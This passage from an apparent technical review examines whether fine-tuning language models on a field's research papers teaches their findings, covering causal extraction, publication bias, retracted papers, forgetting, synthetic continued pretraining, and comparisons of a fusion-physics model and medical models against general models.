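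Models can also miss most of the causal links in longer texts. Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, collected 292 papers that each included a diagram of causes and effects. They removed the diagram and explicit references to it, gave ten models the remaining text and the number of factors, and asked them to rebuild the diagram. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, reached an F1 of 0.535. Most of the links it drew were defensible (precision 0.85), but it recovered only about 30% of the links in the original diagrams (a weighted figure that counts central links for more). Across all models, fewer than 1.1% of the matched links pointed the wrong way.

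The stronger models mostly err by leaving causes out, and they rarely reverse one. For a paper on farming in a Chinese mountain region, DeepSeek R1 mentioned rainfall in its reasoning but omitted it from its diagram, and it added flexible loans as a cause of growing cash crops. The test is a little harsh, since about 12% of the factors in the papers' diagrams appear nowhere in the text. But when Saklad and colleagues gave the models the full list of factors, the best score rose only slightly, to 0.55. A pipeline with the same weakness would produce pairs that are fine individually but together teach an unbalanced picture of what causes crashes.

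### Faults in the papers themselves

Even perfect pairs would pass on the faults of the literature. Studies that find an effect are easier to publish than studies that find nothing, and this publication bias distorts effect sizes too. Suppose wet pavement really makes crashes only 1.1 times as frequent, and many small studies estimate this ratio with a standard error of 0.15 on the logarithmic scale. An estimate is then a statistically significant increase only if it exceeds

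e^(1.96 × 0.15) ≈ 1.34

About one study in eleven will reach statistical significance by luck. If journals published only those, every published ratio would be at least 1.34, an increase more than three times the true one. A model that had learned each paper perfectly would estimate the chance that the wet road caused a given crash at 25% or more, when the true ratio supports a minimum of only 9%. Real journals are less strict, but choosing papers from top-ranked journals, as the freeway study did, doesn't recover the unpublished results.

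Contradictory findings cause trouble even when every study is sound. Suppose ten pairs have the same prompt, about whether rain makes freeway crashes more severe. Seven answers are "yes" and three are "no", perhaps because drivers slow down more on some roads. Fine-tuning minimizes the average loss, which for this prompt is

L = −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

where p is the probability the model gives to "yes". The minimum is at p = 0.7. A model that always outputs its most probable answer will then answer "yes" every time, and a model that samples will answer "no" three times in ten. In neither case does the user learn that the studies disagree. The proportion also reflects how many papers reached each result, with no allowance for how good they were. If the prompts specify the type of road and traffic, some of the contradictions disappear, which is another reason to keep the population in the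 pair.

Retracted papers, which journals have withdrawn because of errors or misconduct, are a more obvious problem but probably a smaller one for a small collection. Thelwall (2026), *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, used a comparison set of about 34,000 ordinary articles that happened to include three retracted ones. At that rate, a collection of 226 papers would most likely contain none, while the 1.3 million documents behind the fusion model would contain over a hundred. Rates differ between fields and publishers.

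Models can't be relied on to identify retracted papers. Thelwall gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed retracted papers and asked whether each had been retracted. The models worked offline, as a lab's own fine-tuned model might. They wrongly answered "no" for 82% to 88% of the papers, although every paper had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. When they correctly answered "yes", their reasons were often wrong. For one article that no journal had retracted, a model produced a complete retraction notice alleging plagiarism.

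Users would rarely ask about retraction anyway. In an earlier study, *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (2025), Thelwall's group asked ChatGPT 4o-mini ten times whether each of 61 claims from retracted papers was true. Two-thirds of the answers were positive. The group also asked ChatGPT to rate the quality of 217 retracted or disputed papers 30 times each, and none of the 6,510 replies mentioned the retraction or dispute, according to The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*.

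Other tools have also done poorly. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (2026) covers nine free tools, and the best, ChatGPT 5, handled only 8 of 15 retracted articles correctly. Three products marketed for scientific work did particularly badly. *AI misuse of retracted literature* used questions about 93 retracted stem cell papers. ChatGPT 4o based its answer on a retracted paper in 74 cases, Grok 3 in 53 and DeepSeek in one. DeepSeek's number may be low only because it seldom identified the paper.

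### What a careful pipeline keeps

Most of these losses are avoidable at modest cost. For the wet-pavement finding, a careful pipeline would store something like this, and write the training answer from all of it:

| Field | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Source | The paper's permanent identifier, and the passage with the result |
| Population | Which freeways, which years, what traffic |
| Comparison and outcome | Wet against dry pavement; crashes per mile driven |
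| Effect size | 1.5, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 2.0 |
| Design | Observational |
| Type of claim | Association |
| Not separated | Darkness, poor visibility |

The last three fields let the answer show what *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) calls causal caution, which means stating that the evidence can't establish a cause, naming the specific obstacles, and proposing a study that could settle the question. A few hundred such answers would at least give a model examples of this caution from its own discipline.

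The paper's identifier makes later corrections possible. A script can check it against the Retraction Watch Database or PubMed, a check that MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* recommends for important articles. Checking the file itself isn't enough, because a saved PDF may not show the retraction. Even when it does, models often overlook a bold "RETRACTED" stamp across the page, as Tay found in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*. If a journal retracts a paper after the training, the developers can delete the pairs made from it and retrain from the original model, which takes about an hour for a run like the one in the freeway study.

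The pairs also need checking. Zyskind's results suggest having a model compare each finished pair with the full article in a separate step, since the models caught most of their own overstatements in that step. People still need to check the pairs too, because *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) found, in experiments with older models, that exaggeration was hardest to detect when direct causal claims were involved, which are the claims that matter here.

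Human checkers need written rules, too. Two annotators working independently on *PubMedCausal* agreed on whether a passage made a causal claim in 90% of cases. Since most passages made none, they would have agreed on about 81% by chance. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect), was only 0.48. A panel then settled the disputed cases.

If the experts check 100 pairs drawn at random and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3% at the usual 95% confidence level, or 60 bad pairs in a set of 2,000. It's better to spread the sample over many papers than to check every pair from a few, because misreading one paper, such as mistaking a study of crash severity for a study of crash frequency, can introduce errors into all the pairs made from it.

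## Does fine-tuning teach the findings or cause new errors?

Accurate training pairs help only if the model learns what they contain, and learning new facts can make it less accurate about those it already knew. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) measured both effects in an experiment that several later studies build on.

"Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?" tested PaLM 2, a Google model, on simple facts from Wikidata, a public database, turned into questions such as "What is the capital of Toledo District?" Before any fine-tuning, the study put each question to the model in ten prompts with different worked examples. For each prompt, it recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, then sorted the facts by how often each kind of answer was correct.

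| Group | Most probable answer | Sampled answers | Share of facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highly known | Always right | | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

The researchers then fine-tuned copies of the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested each copy on questions outside its training set. Accuracy on these questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the training set. By then the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had learned everything in the training set, and its accuracy on the other questions had dropped.

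The unknown facts probably take longer to learn because they have little in common. Once a model has learned the format of short questions and short answers, it can produce thousands of facts already stored in its weights. For each unknown fact, it has to learn a new link between a name and an answer, and learning one link doesn't help with the next.

Gekhman and colleagues summed up the effect on test accuracy, in percent, with a fitted line:

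accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the training set made up of known facts the model has learned so far, and u is the same share for unknown facts. If half of the training set is unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points. In the experiment, accuracy for such a set fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 epochs. Training only on unknown facts did far more harm. After 50 epochs, that model answered 56% of the highly known test questions correctly, down from 96% at its best stopping point. Errors also increased on types of question absent from the training set.

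The experiment suggested three remedies: stop training early, remove the unknown facts, or replace their answers with "I don't know". With the third, the model answered only 56% to 59% of the questions, but its accuracy on those stayed at 61.8% however long training ran. These remedies suit a developer who wants a polite assistant, but researchers who want a model to learn their field's findings would have to give up on teaching it many of them.

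Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, and only on one-line answers. *Gradual Learning* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2024) used the same four groups with two other models, and trained them with LoRA at rank 64 on "maybe known" facts alone. Even this mild training moved 14% of the highly known facts to a lower group in Llama 3 8B and 21% in Qwen2 7B, although some of that movement is noise from repeating the questions. Fine-tuning can also bring out facts a model has half learned, but it rarely supplies missing ones. The training moved 31% to 43% of the weakly known facts into a higher group without including any of them, but only 3% to 8% of the unknown facts moved up.

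### What happens to the old facts

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, looked for the cause of the errors that fine-tuning introduces. Their training set had 8,000 highly known facts, which teach the model the question format, and 8,000 unknown ones, which it has to learn. They kept a third set of highly known facts out of training. The facts are unrelated (knowing one state's capital doesn't help with another's), so a wrong answer on the third set suggests that the model can no longer answer a question it could answer before fine-tuning.

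In the main model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, accuracy on the held-out facts rose to 93% during the first epoch or two. It then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the new facts, and levelled off once it had learned them all. In a control run without new facts, held-out accuracy stayed high to the end, so the loss came from the new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

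The table shows where each version of the training ended up.

| Training | New facts answered correctly | Held-out old facts answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known facts only | | 95.8% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | about 95% | 81.4% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

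Models of this kind alternate attention and feed-forward layers. Attention layers carry information from one token to another, while feed-forward layers process each token separately and seem to store many of the model's facts. Training only the attention layers protected the old facts because the model learned almost no new ones. It still learned the question format, with 94.6% accuracy on the known facts in the training set. This method would suit someone who only wants answers in the style of a road safety report.

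This trick didn't work for larger models, with 7 to 8 billion weights. Training all the weights in their attention layers still allowed enough new learning to cause forgetting, so Kaplan and colleagues had to train only one of the several matrices in each attention layer.

The larger models forgot less under standard fine-tuning. They ended at 85% to 86% on the held-out facts, against 95% to 97% in the control run. But they lost 18 to 19 points on facts in the "maybe known" group. A model of this size probably recalls the capital of France much more reliably than how ramp spacing affects sideswipe crashes, so the loss on "maybe known" facts may be the better guide for a specialist field.

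Fine-tuning modestly reduces factual accuracy when new facts are a small part of the training data. Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers in which facts appear only incidentally. Accuracy on held-out facts ended 7.4 points below its peak, but only 2.6 points below where it had started. The test had 229 questions, so each was worth 0.4 points. Journal articles are at the other extreme from Alpaca, because journals publish them for their new findings.

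### Does LoRA prevent forgetting?

In the results above, LoRA did not fully preserve the model's original knowledge, even though it freezes the original weights. The model ended about 12 points below the 93% peak at rank 16 and about 10 points below it at rank 64, compared with 15 for standard fine-tuning. The correction LoRA adds to the frozen weights can change answers to questions outside the training set.

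LoRA also learned and forgot more slowly. Its reputation for limiting damage may come from short runs, which do less damage partly because the model learns less. Kaplan and colleagues tried only two ranks, both on the small model and without 4-bit weights. QLoRA changes how the program stores the frozen weights, not how the correction acts on them, so there is little reason to expect it to protect the model better.

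Penalties on changes to the weights did no better. Kaplan and colleagues tried several, and all left the held-out facts between 78% and 84% at their best settings. Self-distillation puts the penalty on the model's output instead. The loss is

loss = task loss + λ × KL(teacher, student)

The task loss is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The student is the model being trained. The teacher is a frozen copy of it, saved after one epoch of training on known facts, when it has learned the format but no new facts. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities have moved from the teacher's, and λ, here 1, is the weight on this divergence.

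Suppose the training set places an invented town in Greece, and the teacher, which is only guessing, gives Italy a probability of 0.5, Greece 0.3 and Spain 0.2. A student with 0.8 for Greece and 0.1 for each of the others has a KL of 0.65. A student with 0.5 for Greece, 0.3 for Italy and 0.2 for Spain has a KL of only 0.10, and Greece is its top answer too. The penalty favors the student that gets the new fact right with the least disturbance to everything else. (The real calculation also sharpens both sets of probabilities first.)

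With this loss, held-out accuracy fell by only about 2 points from its peak, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as under standard fine-tuning. Restricting the penalty to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position worked about as well as using the whole vocabulary, while 76 random tokens gave no protection. The ranking among plausible answers seems to be what needs preserving. In the 7-to-8-billion models, self-distillation prevented about 80% of the forgetting, which makes it the most promising fix so far for anyone who wants to teach new facts. It takes more computation, because every training step needs the teacher's output as well as the student's.

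### Why a narrow field is a hard case

Kaplan and colleagues tested what makes one fact overwrite another. They invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the invented facts in both cases. Learning a million facts about places with realistic names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, compared with at most 4 points for a million facts about places with random identifiers.

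If the model were simply running out of room, both sets should have done similar damage. The same goes for another popular explanation, that training on unknown facts teaches a model a habit of guessing. Two intermediate types of name, with one or two pieces replaced by random characters, gave intermediate results:

| Type of invented name | Similarity to real cities before training | Loss on real places after 10,000 new facts |
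| --- | --- | --- |
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The similarity is between the model's internal representations of the names, which are lists of numbers. A similarity of 1 would mean that two representations point in the same direction.

A simple model of memory explains the pattern. Each training step on a new fact also shifts the scores of the answers to an old question, and

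shift = learning rate × effect of the new answer × overlap

where the overlap is the similarity between the new subject and the old one. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes the answer for Milan toward Greece as well. Many such pushes partly cancel out, so their typical combined size grows with the square root of the number of new facts, and in direct proportion to the overlap. Four times as many facts double the disturbance, and so does twice the overlap. The model forgets an old fact when the disturbance exceeds the lead that the right answer had over its closest rival. Kaplan and colleagues offer this as a qualitative account, good for predicting which facts suffer more but not by how much.

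Papers in a narrow field overlap heavily. A collection on freeway crashes will have one result for wet pavement on urban freeways, a different one for wet pavement on rural freeways, and others for curves, trucks and nighttime. Nobody appears to have run the overlap test on research findings, which are longer and more conditional than "X is in Greece". But if the same explanation holds for findings, a model that learns the urban result will tend to shift its answer for rural freeways too, and the user will have no way to tell.

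### The first few hundred steps

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a very small model, with 44 million weights, from scratch on biographies of invented people. Learning went through three phases. The model first learned general statistics, such as which universities are common. It then stopped improving for a period that grew nearly in proportion to the number of people. It began to learn which person went to which university only after that period.

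In the third phase, as the model learned facts about the people in its training data, it also started giving confident wrong answers about people who weren't in that data, though with less confidence than for those who were.

When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned the finished model on new people, its accuracy on the old ones collapsed within the first few hundred steps. By then it had learned almost nothing about the new people. Mixing old biographies into the training set helped accuracy recover later but didn't prevent the initial collapse. Fine-tuning on a subset of the old people didn't cause this collapse.

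This result is more worrying than the earlier one, in which damage came mainly late and early stopping avoided it. The difference may come from the models. A tiny network trained only on biographies is easier to disrupt than an 8-billion-weight model trained on much of the internet. It also had no new question format to learn, and learning the format is what raised accuracy at first in the other experiments. Still, the run in the freeway study was short, at 180 steps, and a short run isn't necessarily safe.

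A short fine-tuning run on road safety papers might reach only the first of the three phases. The model would then have learned which causes the papers mention most often, but not which conditions each finding applies to, so it would fluently name common causes for any crash.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) also used invented biographies in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, but with larger models and four separate types of fact: birth year, death year, university and field of study. They first taught the model facts about 2,000 people, then fine-tuned it for three epochs on questions about half of them and tested it on the other half. When the fine-tuning questions about birth years were about people new to the model, its accuracy on birth years in the test fell from 55% to 25%. Accuracy on the other three types fell only slightly, because the fine-tuning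 questions on those still included people the model knew.

Even a small number of new facts did marked damage if the training data included no facts of the same type that the model already knew, and this mattered more than the overall share of new facts. Training pairs made only from the results sections of recent papers could easily have this problem, since the model may not already know any facts of the type "effect size in a particular study".

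Errors also spread by wording more than by meaning. Dang and colleagues trained the model on a task with unknown facts and then varied the test questions:

| Test question compared with the training question | Loss of accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| The same | 25.6 points |
| Similar wording, same meaning | 18.8 points |
| Similar wording, different meaning | 16.6 points |
| Different wording, same meaning | 6.7 points |
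| Different wording, different meaning | 5.9 points |

This is a second reason, besides making the model more flexible, to vary the wording when a pipeline produces pairs from a fixed template ("How does X affect the frequency of freeway crashes?").

The two groups disagree about the mechanism. Dang and colleagues found that the model's attention to the person's name fell after it learned new facts, and that holding the output of the attention layers steady during training reduced the errors. Zucchet and colleagues found stable attention patterns and reproduced the collapse in a network with no attention layers, so they attribute it to the feed-forward layers. Kaplan and colleagues found that training the feed-forward layers alone caused all the usual damage, which fits the second explanation better. Both explanations could be partly right, since attention in later layers depends on the output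 of earlier feed-forward layers.

There is more agreement on the remedy, which is to keep some known facts in the training data. Dang and colleagues found that when known facts made up 20% of the training set and came last, accuracy nearly matched that of a model trained only on known facts. Shuffling the same facts into the rest worked less well. Adding known facts at the end would take little extra compute in a one-hour run like the crash model's.

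### A small test with unfamiliar names

*Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (Porwal et al., 2026) describes a run similar in size and method to the freeway one. The researchers used QLoRA to fine-tune Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, on 1,260 question-and-answer pairs about the documentation for the Lamini software library. Training lasted four epochs, or roughly 300 steps.

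GPT-4 graded about 80% of the model's answers to the test questions as correct, but these questions were very similar to the training questions. The answers were also almost twice the expected length, and nearly half of the correct ones contained extra details. In some wrong answers, the model confidently made up claims, such as that the library can process audio and video.

Porwal and colleagues then checked whether the model had learned the 39 function names that were new in this documentation. They divided the names into 23 that make the function's purpose obvious, such as "cancel_job", and 16 that don't, such as "test_cache". They tested the names in stages, and a name had to pass each stage to reach the next.

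| Stage | Obvious names (23) | Unfamiliar names (16) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Describe what the function does | 20 | 3 |
| Give the name when asked for a function that does this | 9 | 0 |
| Pick the name from five similar ones | 1 | 0 |
| Compare it with a similar function elsewhere | 0 | 0 |

The paper's main result, 0% retrieval of unfamiliar names, is therefore based on three names. The stronger evidence is that the model had already failed the first stage on 13 of the 16. Its result for obvious names is equally informative, with one right answer in nine, when picking at random from five options should give about two. The model had apparently been working out what the functions do from their names, and it couldn't tell the real name from an equally sensible alternative.

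The test is limited because Llama 2 is old and small, a language model wrote the reference descriptions, and software documentation isn't a research literature. Porwal and colleagues also suspect that 1,260 pairs were too few, but a university group with a few hundred papers will usually have about that many.

Most road safety terms are self-explanatory, like the name "cancel_job". Anyone can guess that a wet surface lengthens stopping distances, so a sensible answer about wet roads doesn't show that a model learned anything from the papers. A better question would have an answer that nobody could guess, such as the size of the effect in one study or the type of road where the usual effect disappeared.

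### Teaching a fact by restating it

Fine-tuning can still teach a model the findings in a literature, but the method is quite different from training on a few pairs per paper.

In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 3 8B, the same size and generation of model as in the freeway study, with four-option questions about 265 articles and short books (about 1.3 million tokens). The model had to answer without being given the texts. It got 39.5% right before continued pretraining on the raw texts and did worse afterwards. Yang and colleagues suggest that the narrow material harmed the model's general abilities, and that each fact appeared in too few forms.

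They then had GPT-4 expand the collection. For each text, GPT-4 first listed the important people, places and concepts. It then went through a great many combinations of two or three of them, writing a new passage about how they are related in the text. For a paper on wet pavement, one passage might relate pavement to darkness, another might relate darkness to truck traffic, and a third might relate all three. This produced 455 million tokens, 350 times the original. Training on them raised accuracy to 56.2%. Each doubling of the synthetic text improved accuracy by roughly the same amount, so the last few points required by far the most text.

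Plain paraphrasing improved accuracy much more slowly. Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) found the same in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, using Llama 3.1 8B and obscure questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. In their method, Active Reading, a model proposes ways to study a particular document, such as drawing up a timeline or linking a new fact to a familiar one, then writes training text in each of those ways. Every method that generated text produced about 4 billion words.

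| Training on the source documents | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| None | 7% |
| Repeating the documents | 16% |
| Paraphrases | 26% |
| Generated questions and answers | 48% |
| Active Reading | 66% |
| No training, but with the right document in the prompt | 66% |

That impressive result shows that an 8-billion-weight model can store a great deal of detail. The model did less well on questions about companies' financial reports, many of which require some reasoning. It scored 27% after Active Reading, while the untuned model scored 44% with the document in the prompt. Recall also got substantially worse when Lin and colleagues added 4 or 16 times as many documents. They fixed this by using a much higher learning rate and including a large share of general text in the training data.

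Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *SPA* that a simpler method does about as well or better. They repeatedly run seven fixed prompts, which ask for key concepts, case studies, a teacher's explanation and so on. With 5 generated texts for each of 200 Wikipedia passages, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 58% of questions correctly. With 27 texts per passage, it answered 71% correctly. They tested up to 3,200 texts per passage.

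It is still unclear how many restatements are enough. Yang and colleagues put the number at hundreds to thousands per fact. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li in which five were enough, but its own experiments use 200 to 300 short texts for each invented subject to better resemble natural text. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), repeating the same text helped up to about 20 times, after which performance dropped sharply. Paraphrasing raised this limit to about 40, but only in models with at least 7 billion weights. Large batches with plenty of general text prevented the drop about as well as paraphrasing did.

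Nearly all these recipes mix general text into the training to protect older abilities, so they don't contradict the findings on forgetting. But they leave unmeasured the damage to facts closely related to the new ones, where Kaplan and colleagues found most of it. Dang and colleagues also tested continued pretraining and found that errors grew with the number of training steps. This matters for a recipe that multiplies the text by 350, because it needs many steps. In a short run, learning new people's birth years cut accuracy on those of familiar people from 66% to 56%. With ten times the data, accuracy fell from 82% to 13%.

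### Do a few hundred papers meet the condition?

Training a model once on 226 papers almost certainly won't teach it their findings. At around 8,000 tokens each, the papers total 1.8 million tokens. Yang and colleagues' model got worse when trained on the raw text of a slightly smaller collection. Expanding the 226 papers by the same factor as Yang and colleagues expanded their collection would take about 630 million tokens.

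Using condensed pairs doesn't change the conclusion. With 16 pairs per batch, the freeway study's 180 steps would cover 2,880 pairs, or about 13 per paper, including any repeats. A typical paper has perhaps ten results that a specialist would want to keep, each with its own type of road, comparison and effect size, so the model would see each result about once. Even a batch of 64 would give only about five exposures per result, which would meet the lowest published threshold only if every pair restated its result in a new form.

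Fine-tuning is more likely to teach the model findings that recur across the collection. If forty papers mention that wet pavement makes crashes more likely, the model is trained on forty versions of that finding. But the untuned model could almost certainly have given that answer already. The specific results and their conditions, which would make the model a specialist, each appear only once.

So the run probably taught Llama 3 the format and vocabulary of a crash explanation and made it more likely to mention the causes the field cites most often, but didn't teach it most individual findings. It may also have done little damage, because most of the damage in these experiments occurred as models learned new facts, though the early collapse in Zucchet and colleagues' tiny model makes this less certain. A lab that trains for longer so that the model learns the findings risks more damage,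 unless it also restates them, mixes in familiar material and uses something like self-distillation.

Restating text at this scale would also magnify the writing model's faults. If that model tends to change "is associated with" to "causes", a 350-fold expansion could repeat the stronger claim hundreds of times, and the fine-tuned model would learn it well.

A lab can check its own model in an afternoon with about 200 questions on specific results from the papers and 200 on general road safety that the untuned model answers correctly. If the lab runs both sets before and after training, each score has a margin of error of at most about 7 points. That is precise enough to detect a 15-point loss of old knowledge, or to show that the model can't answer questions about the papers it trained on.

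## Does specialised training beat a general model or a literature search?

Two simpler alternatives to fine-tuning a model on a field's papers are to ask a general model directly and to let a general model search and read the papers. The freeway study didn't test either alternative. In October 2026, physicists at Los Alamos National Laboratory and engineers at the chipmaker NVIDIA tested both in *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications*, alongside Prospero, a model they had trained for fusion research.

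In inertial confinement fusion, a laser or another driver crushes a small capsule of hydrogen fuel until its atoms fuse. Experiments are expensive and infrequent, so physicists spend much of their time working out why a few produced the results they did.

Prospero started as an open NVIDIA model with 49 billion weights, derived from Llama 3.3. Its continued pretraining used 17 billion tokens from 1.3 million documents, which the team selected from three large archives using fusion keywords. That is over 9,000 times as much text as the freeway study's 226 papers probably contain. Supervised fine-tuning then used 1,048,592 examples with written-out reasoning. Only about 180,000 of them concerned fusion, and the rest were general mathematics and science. Fusion physicists reviewed 650 of the fusion examples, rewrote many, and kept 450 that they considered rigorous and relevant.

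### How the fusion team scored answers

The test has 250 questions. Two fusion researchers worked independently on each question and its answer. All but one require a written answer rather than a choice between options. The team ran 22 models on every question three times, without internet access. Three language models graded the answers without information about which model had written them.

| Type of question | Weights in the score |
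| --- | --- |
| Numerical | Value 55%, method 20%, units 15%, assumptions and uncertainty 10% |
| Symbolic | Expression 60%, derivation 20%, signs, variables and units 15%, assumptions 5% |
| Conceptual | Required claims 60%, factual correctness 25%, causal explanation 10%, relevance 5% |

Two caps override these weights. A critical error, such as a wrong equation or wrong units, limits the score to 40%, even if the final number is right. A correct value with an invalid or contradictory derivation gets at most 70%. Suppose a model uses an equation that doesn't apply but arrives at the right value, in the right units, with sensible assumptions. The weights alone would give the answer 80%. If at least two of the three graders flag the equation as a critical error, the answer gets 40%.

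Refusals, empty answers and cut-off answers all score zero. A model that declines to answer therefore scores lower than one that makes a serious physics error but gets some of the rest right, so the test rewards guessing. Causal explanation counts for only a tenth of the score on conceptual questions, so a model could score well on them and still be poor at explaining why something happened.

The three graders were reasonably consistent. Any two agreed on 60% to 76% of the rubric points and 82% to 88% of the critical errors, and the team used the median score. The physicists agreed with all 30 judgements they checked, but these covered only ten questions. Two of the graders, GPT-5.4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron Ultra, were also among the models being tested. All three graders ranked the same three models highest, in the same order, so any bias toward their own answers probably had little effect.

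### Prospero against its base and the general models

Prospero scored about 40 out of 100, 10.7 points more than its base model. The team gave the top general models no special fusion training, yet they scored far higher: 69.2 for Claude Sonnet 5, 65.9 for Inkling Small, 63.2 for GPT-5.4 and 58.3 for Nemotron Ultra. GPT-5.4 was by then several versions behind OpenAI's best model.

| Type of question | Base model | Prospero | Claude Sonnet 5 |
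| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qualitative reasoning (73) | 32.3 | 51.7 | 71.2 |
| Writing down an equation (52) | 34.8 | 46.1 | 73.0 |
| Symbolic derivation (60) | 33.1 | 39.5 | 74.0 |
| Numerical calculation (64) | 18.8 | 23.2 | 58.9 |

Training added 19 points on qualitative questions and only 4 on numerical ones. Physics papers plausibly teach a model which effects matter and how physicists talk about them, but improve its calculations less. So Prospero's explanations improved much more than the calculations that could support them. The general models had trouble with numbers too. The graders found critical errors in 58% to 71% of numerical answers, depending on the model.

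Prospero's score rose on 169 of the 250 questions, stayed the same on 28 and fell on 53. Some of the falls must be noise, since two runs of the same model would also differ on many questions. Others look like real losses. One question asked for the speed of a capsule's shell as the laser burns off its outer surface, which pushes the rest inward like a rocket. The answer is the standard rocket equation,

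u = u_ex ln(M₀/M)

where u_ex is the exhaust speed, M₀ the starting mass and M the mass left. The base model got this right in two attempts out of three. Prospero counted the momentum of the burnt-off material twice and never got it right. Fine-tuning had apparently damaged something the model used to know.

Some of Prospero's gains over the base model reflect real fusion knowledge. When asked for the main instabilities in which one wave in a plasma splits into two, Prospero named all three correctly. The base model left out two-plasmon decay and listed a four-wave process instead. Other gains have little to do with fusion. One question was how much stronger the electrical force between two protons is than the gravitational force. The base model's answer was too large by eleven orders of magnitude, while Prospero's accounted for the fact that the distance cancels out.

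### Where did the gain come from?

The fusion team acknowledges that the value of continued pretraining is unknown because they didn't test it separately from supervised fine-tuning. If supervised fine-tuning accounts for the whole gain, the computing time spent training on the 1.3 million documents was wasted.

Another problem, which the team doesn't discuss, is that Prospero may have improved partly because it got better at physics in general. About 83% of the fine-tuning examples were general mathematics and science problems. The scores by topic are mixed evidence. Fusion concepts and ignition, among the most specialized topics in the test, gained only 7.4 and 6.4 points, less than the average, but laser-plasma interactions, another specialized topic, gained 15.7. The largest gains, about 24 points, were in two small groups with 14 and 11 questions. Testing a version of the model fine-tuned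 only on the general problems would have helped to show whether general training explains part of the improvement.

The best evidence that both stages can matter comes from a similar model. In *OmniScience*, Prabhakar, Islam and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 70B on 35 billion tokens of scientific text, then on instructions, and finally on worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. They report that both the scientific text and the worked solutions were critical to its performance. The finished model scored 72.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, compared with 71.5% for DeepSeek-R1. Claude 3.7 and Grok 3, the best general models in the comparison, scored 78% and 80%. The whole process took about 23,000 hours of graphics-card time, going by the training times in the paper, whereas the freeway model took one hour.

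### A formula outside its range

The fusion team also gave the models a problem that shows what a score of 69 leaves out. When a light fluid pushes on a heavy one, small ripples between them grow, and in a fusion capsule this can ruin the implosion. The prompt described a ripple 1 micrometer high with a wavelength of 100 micrometers, and asked for its height after 1 and 3.3 nanoseconds. While a ripple is small, its height is

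η(t) = η₀ cosh(γt), with γ = √(Agk)

where η₀ is the starting height, A measures the contrast in density, g is the acceleration and k is 2π divided by the wavelength. With the numbers in the prompt, γ is about 1.6 per nanosecond. The formula gives 2.6 micrometers after 1 nanosecond, which is right, and 100 micrometers after 3.3.

The second number is badly wrong. In the team's simplest model, the formula stops applying after about 1.9 nanoseconds, when the ripple reaches a tenth of its wavelength. The ripple then grows at a constant speed and reaches only about 33 micrometers.

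None of the top four models got the second height right. The answers from Claude Sonnet 5 and Inkling Small included a warning that the small-ripple formula no longer held. Nemotron Ultra applied it to both times without comment, and GPT-5.4 did the same with a purely exponential formula, which also holds only while the ripple is small. Giving the newer GPT-5.6 Sol access to documents improved its discussion of this limit but didn't produce the right answer, whereas a reworded prompt that described the two phases of growth did. The models could apply a formula for small ripples, but an expert had to point out where it stops working. A road safety model that applied a result for urban freeways to a rural one would be making the same kind of mistake.

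### Medical models and their general rivals

Medicine has a longer history of specialized models, and the early results were mixed. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) cite a 2024 finding by Öncel and colleagues that extra pretraining can fail, or even do harm, when the new text is too different from the model's original training text. Doll and colleagues also tested BioMistral, a 2024 model with continued pretraining on biomedical articles. It averaged 43.6% on German medical questions, while an ordinary Mistral model of the same size got 49.7%. The German questions put BioMistral at a disadvantage, because its training text was mostly English.

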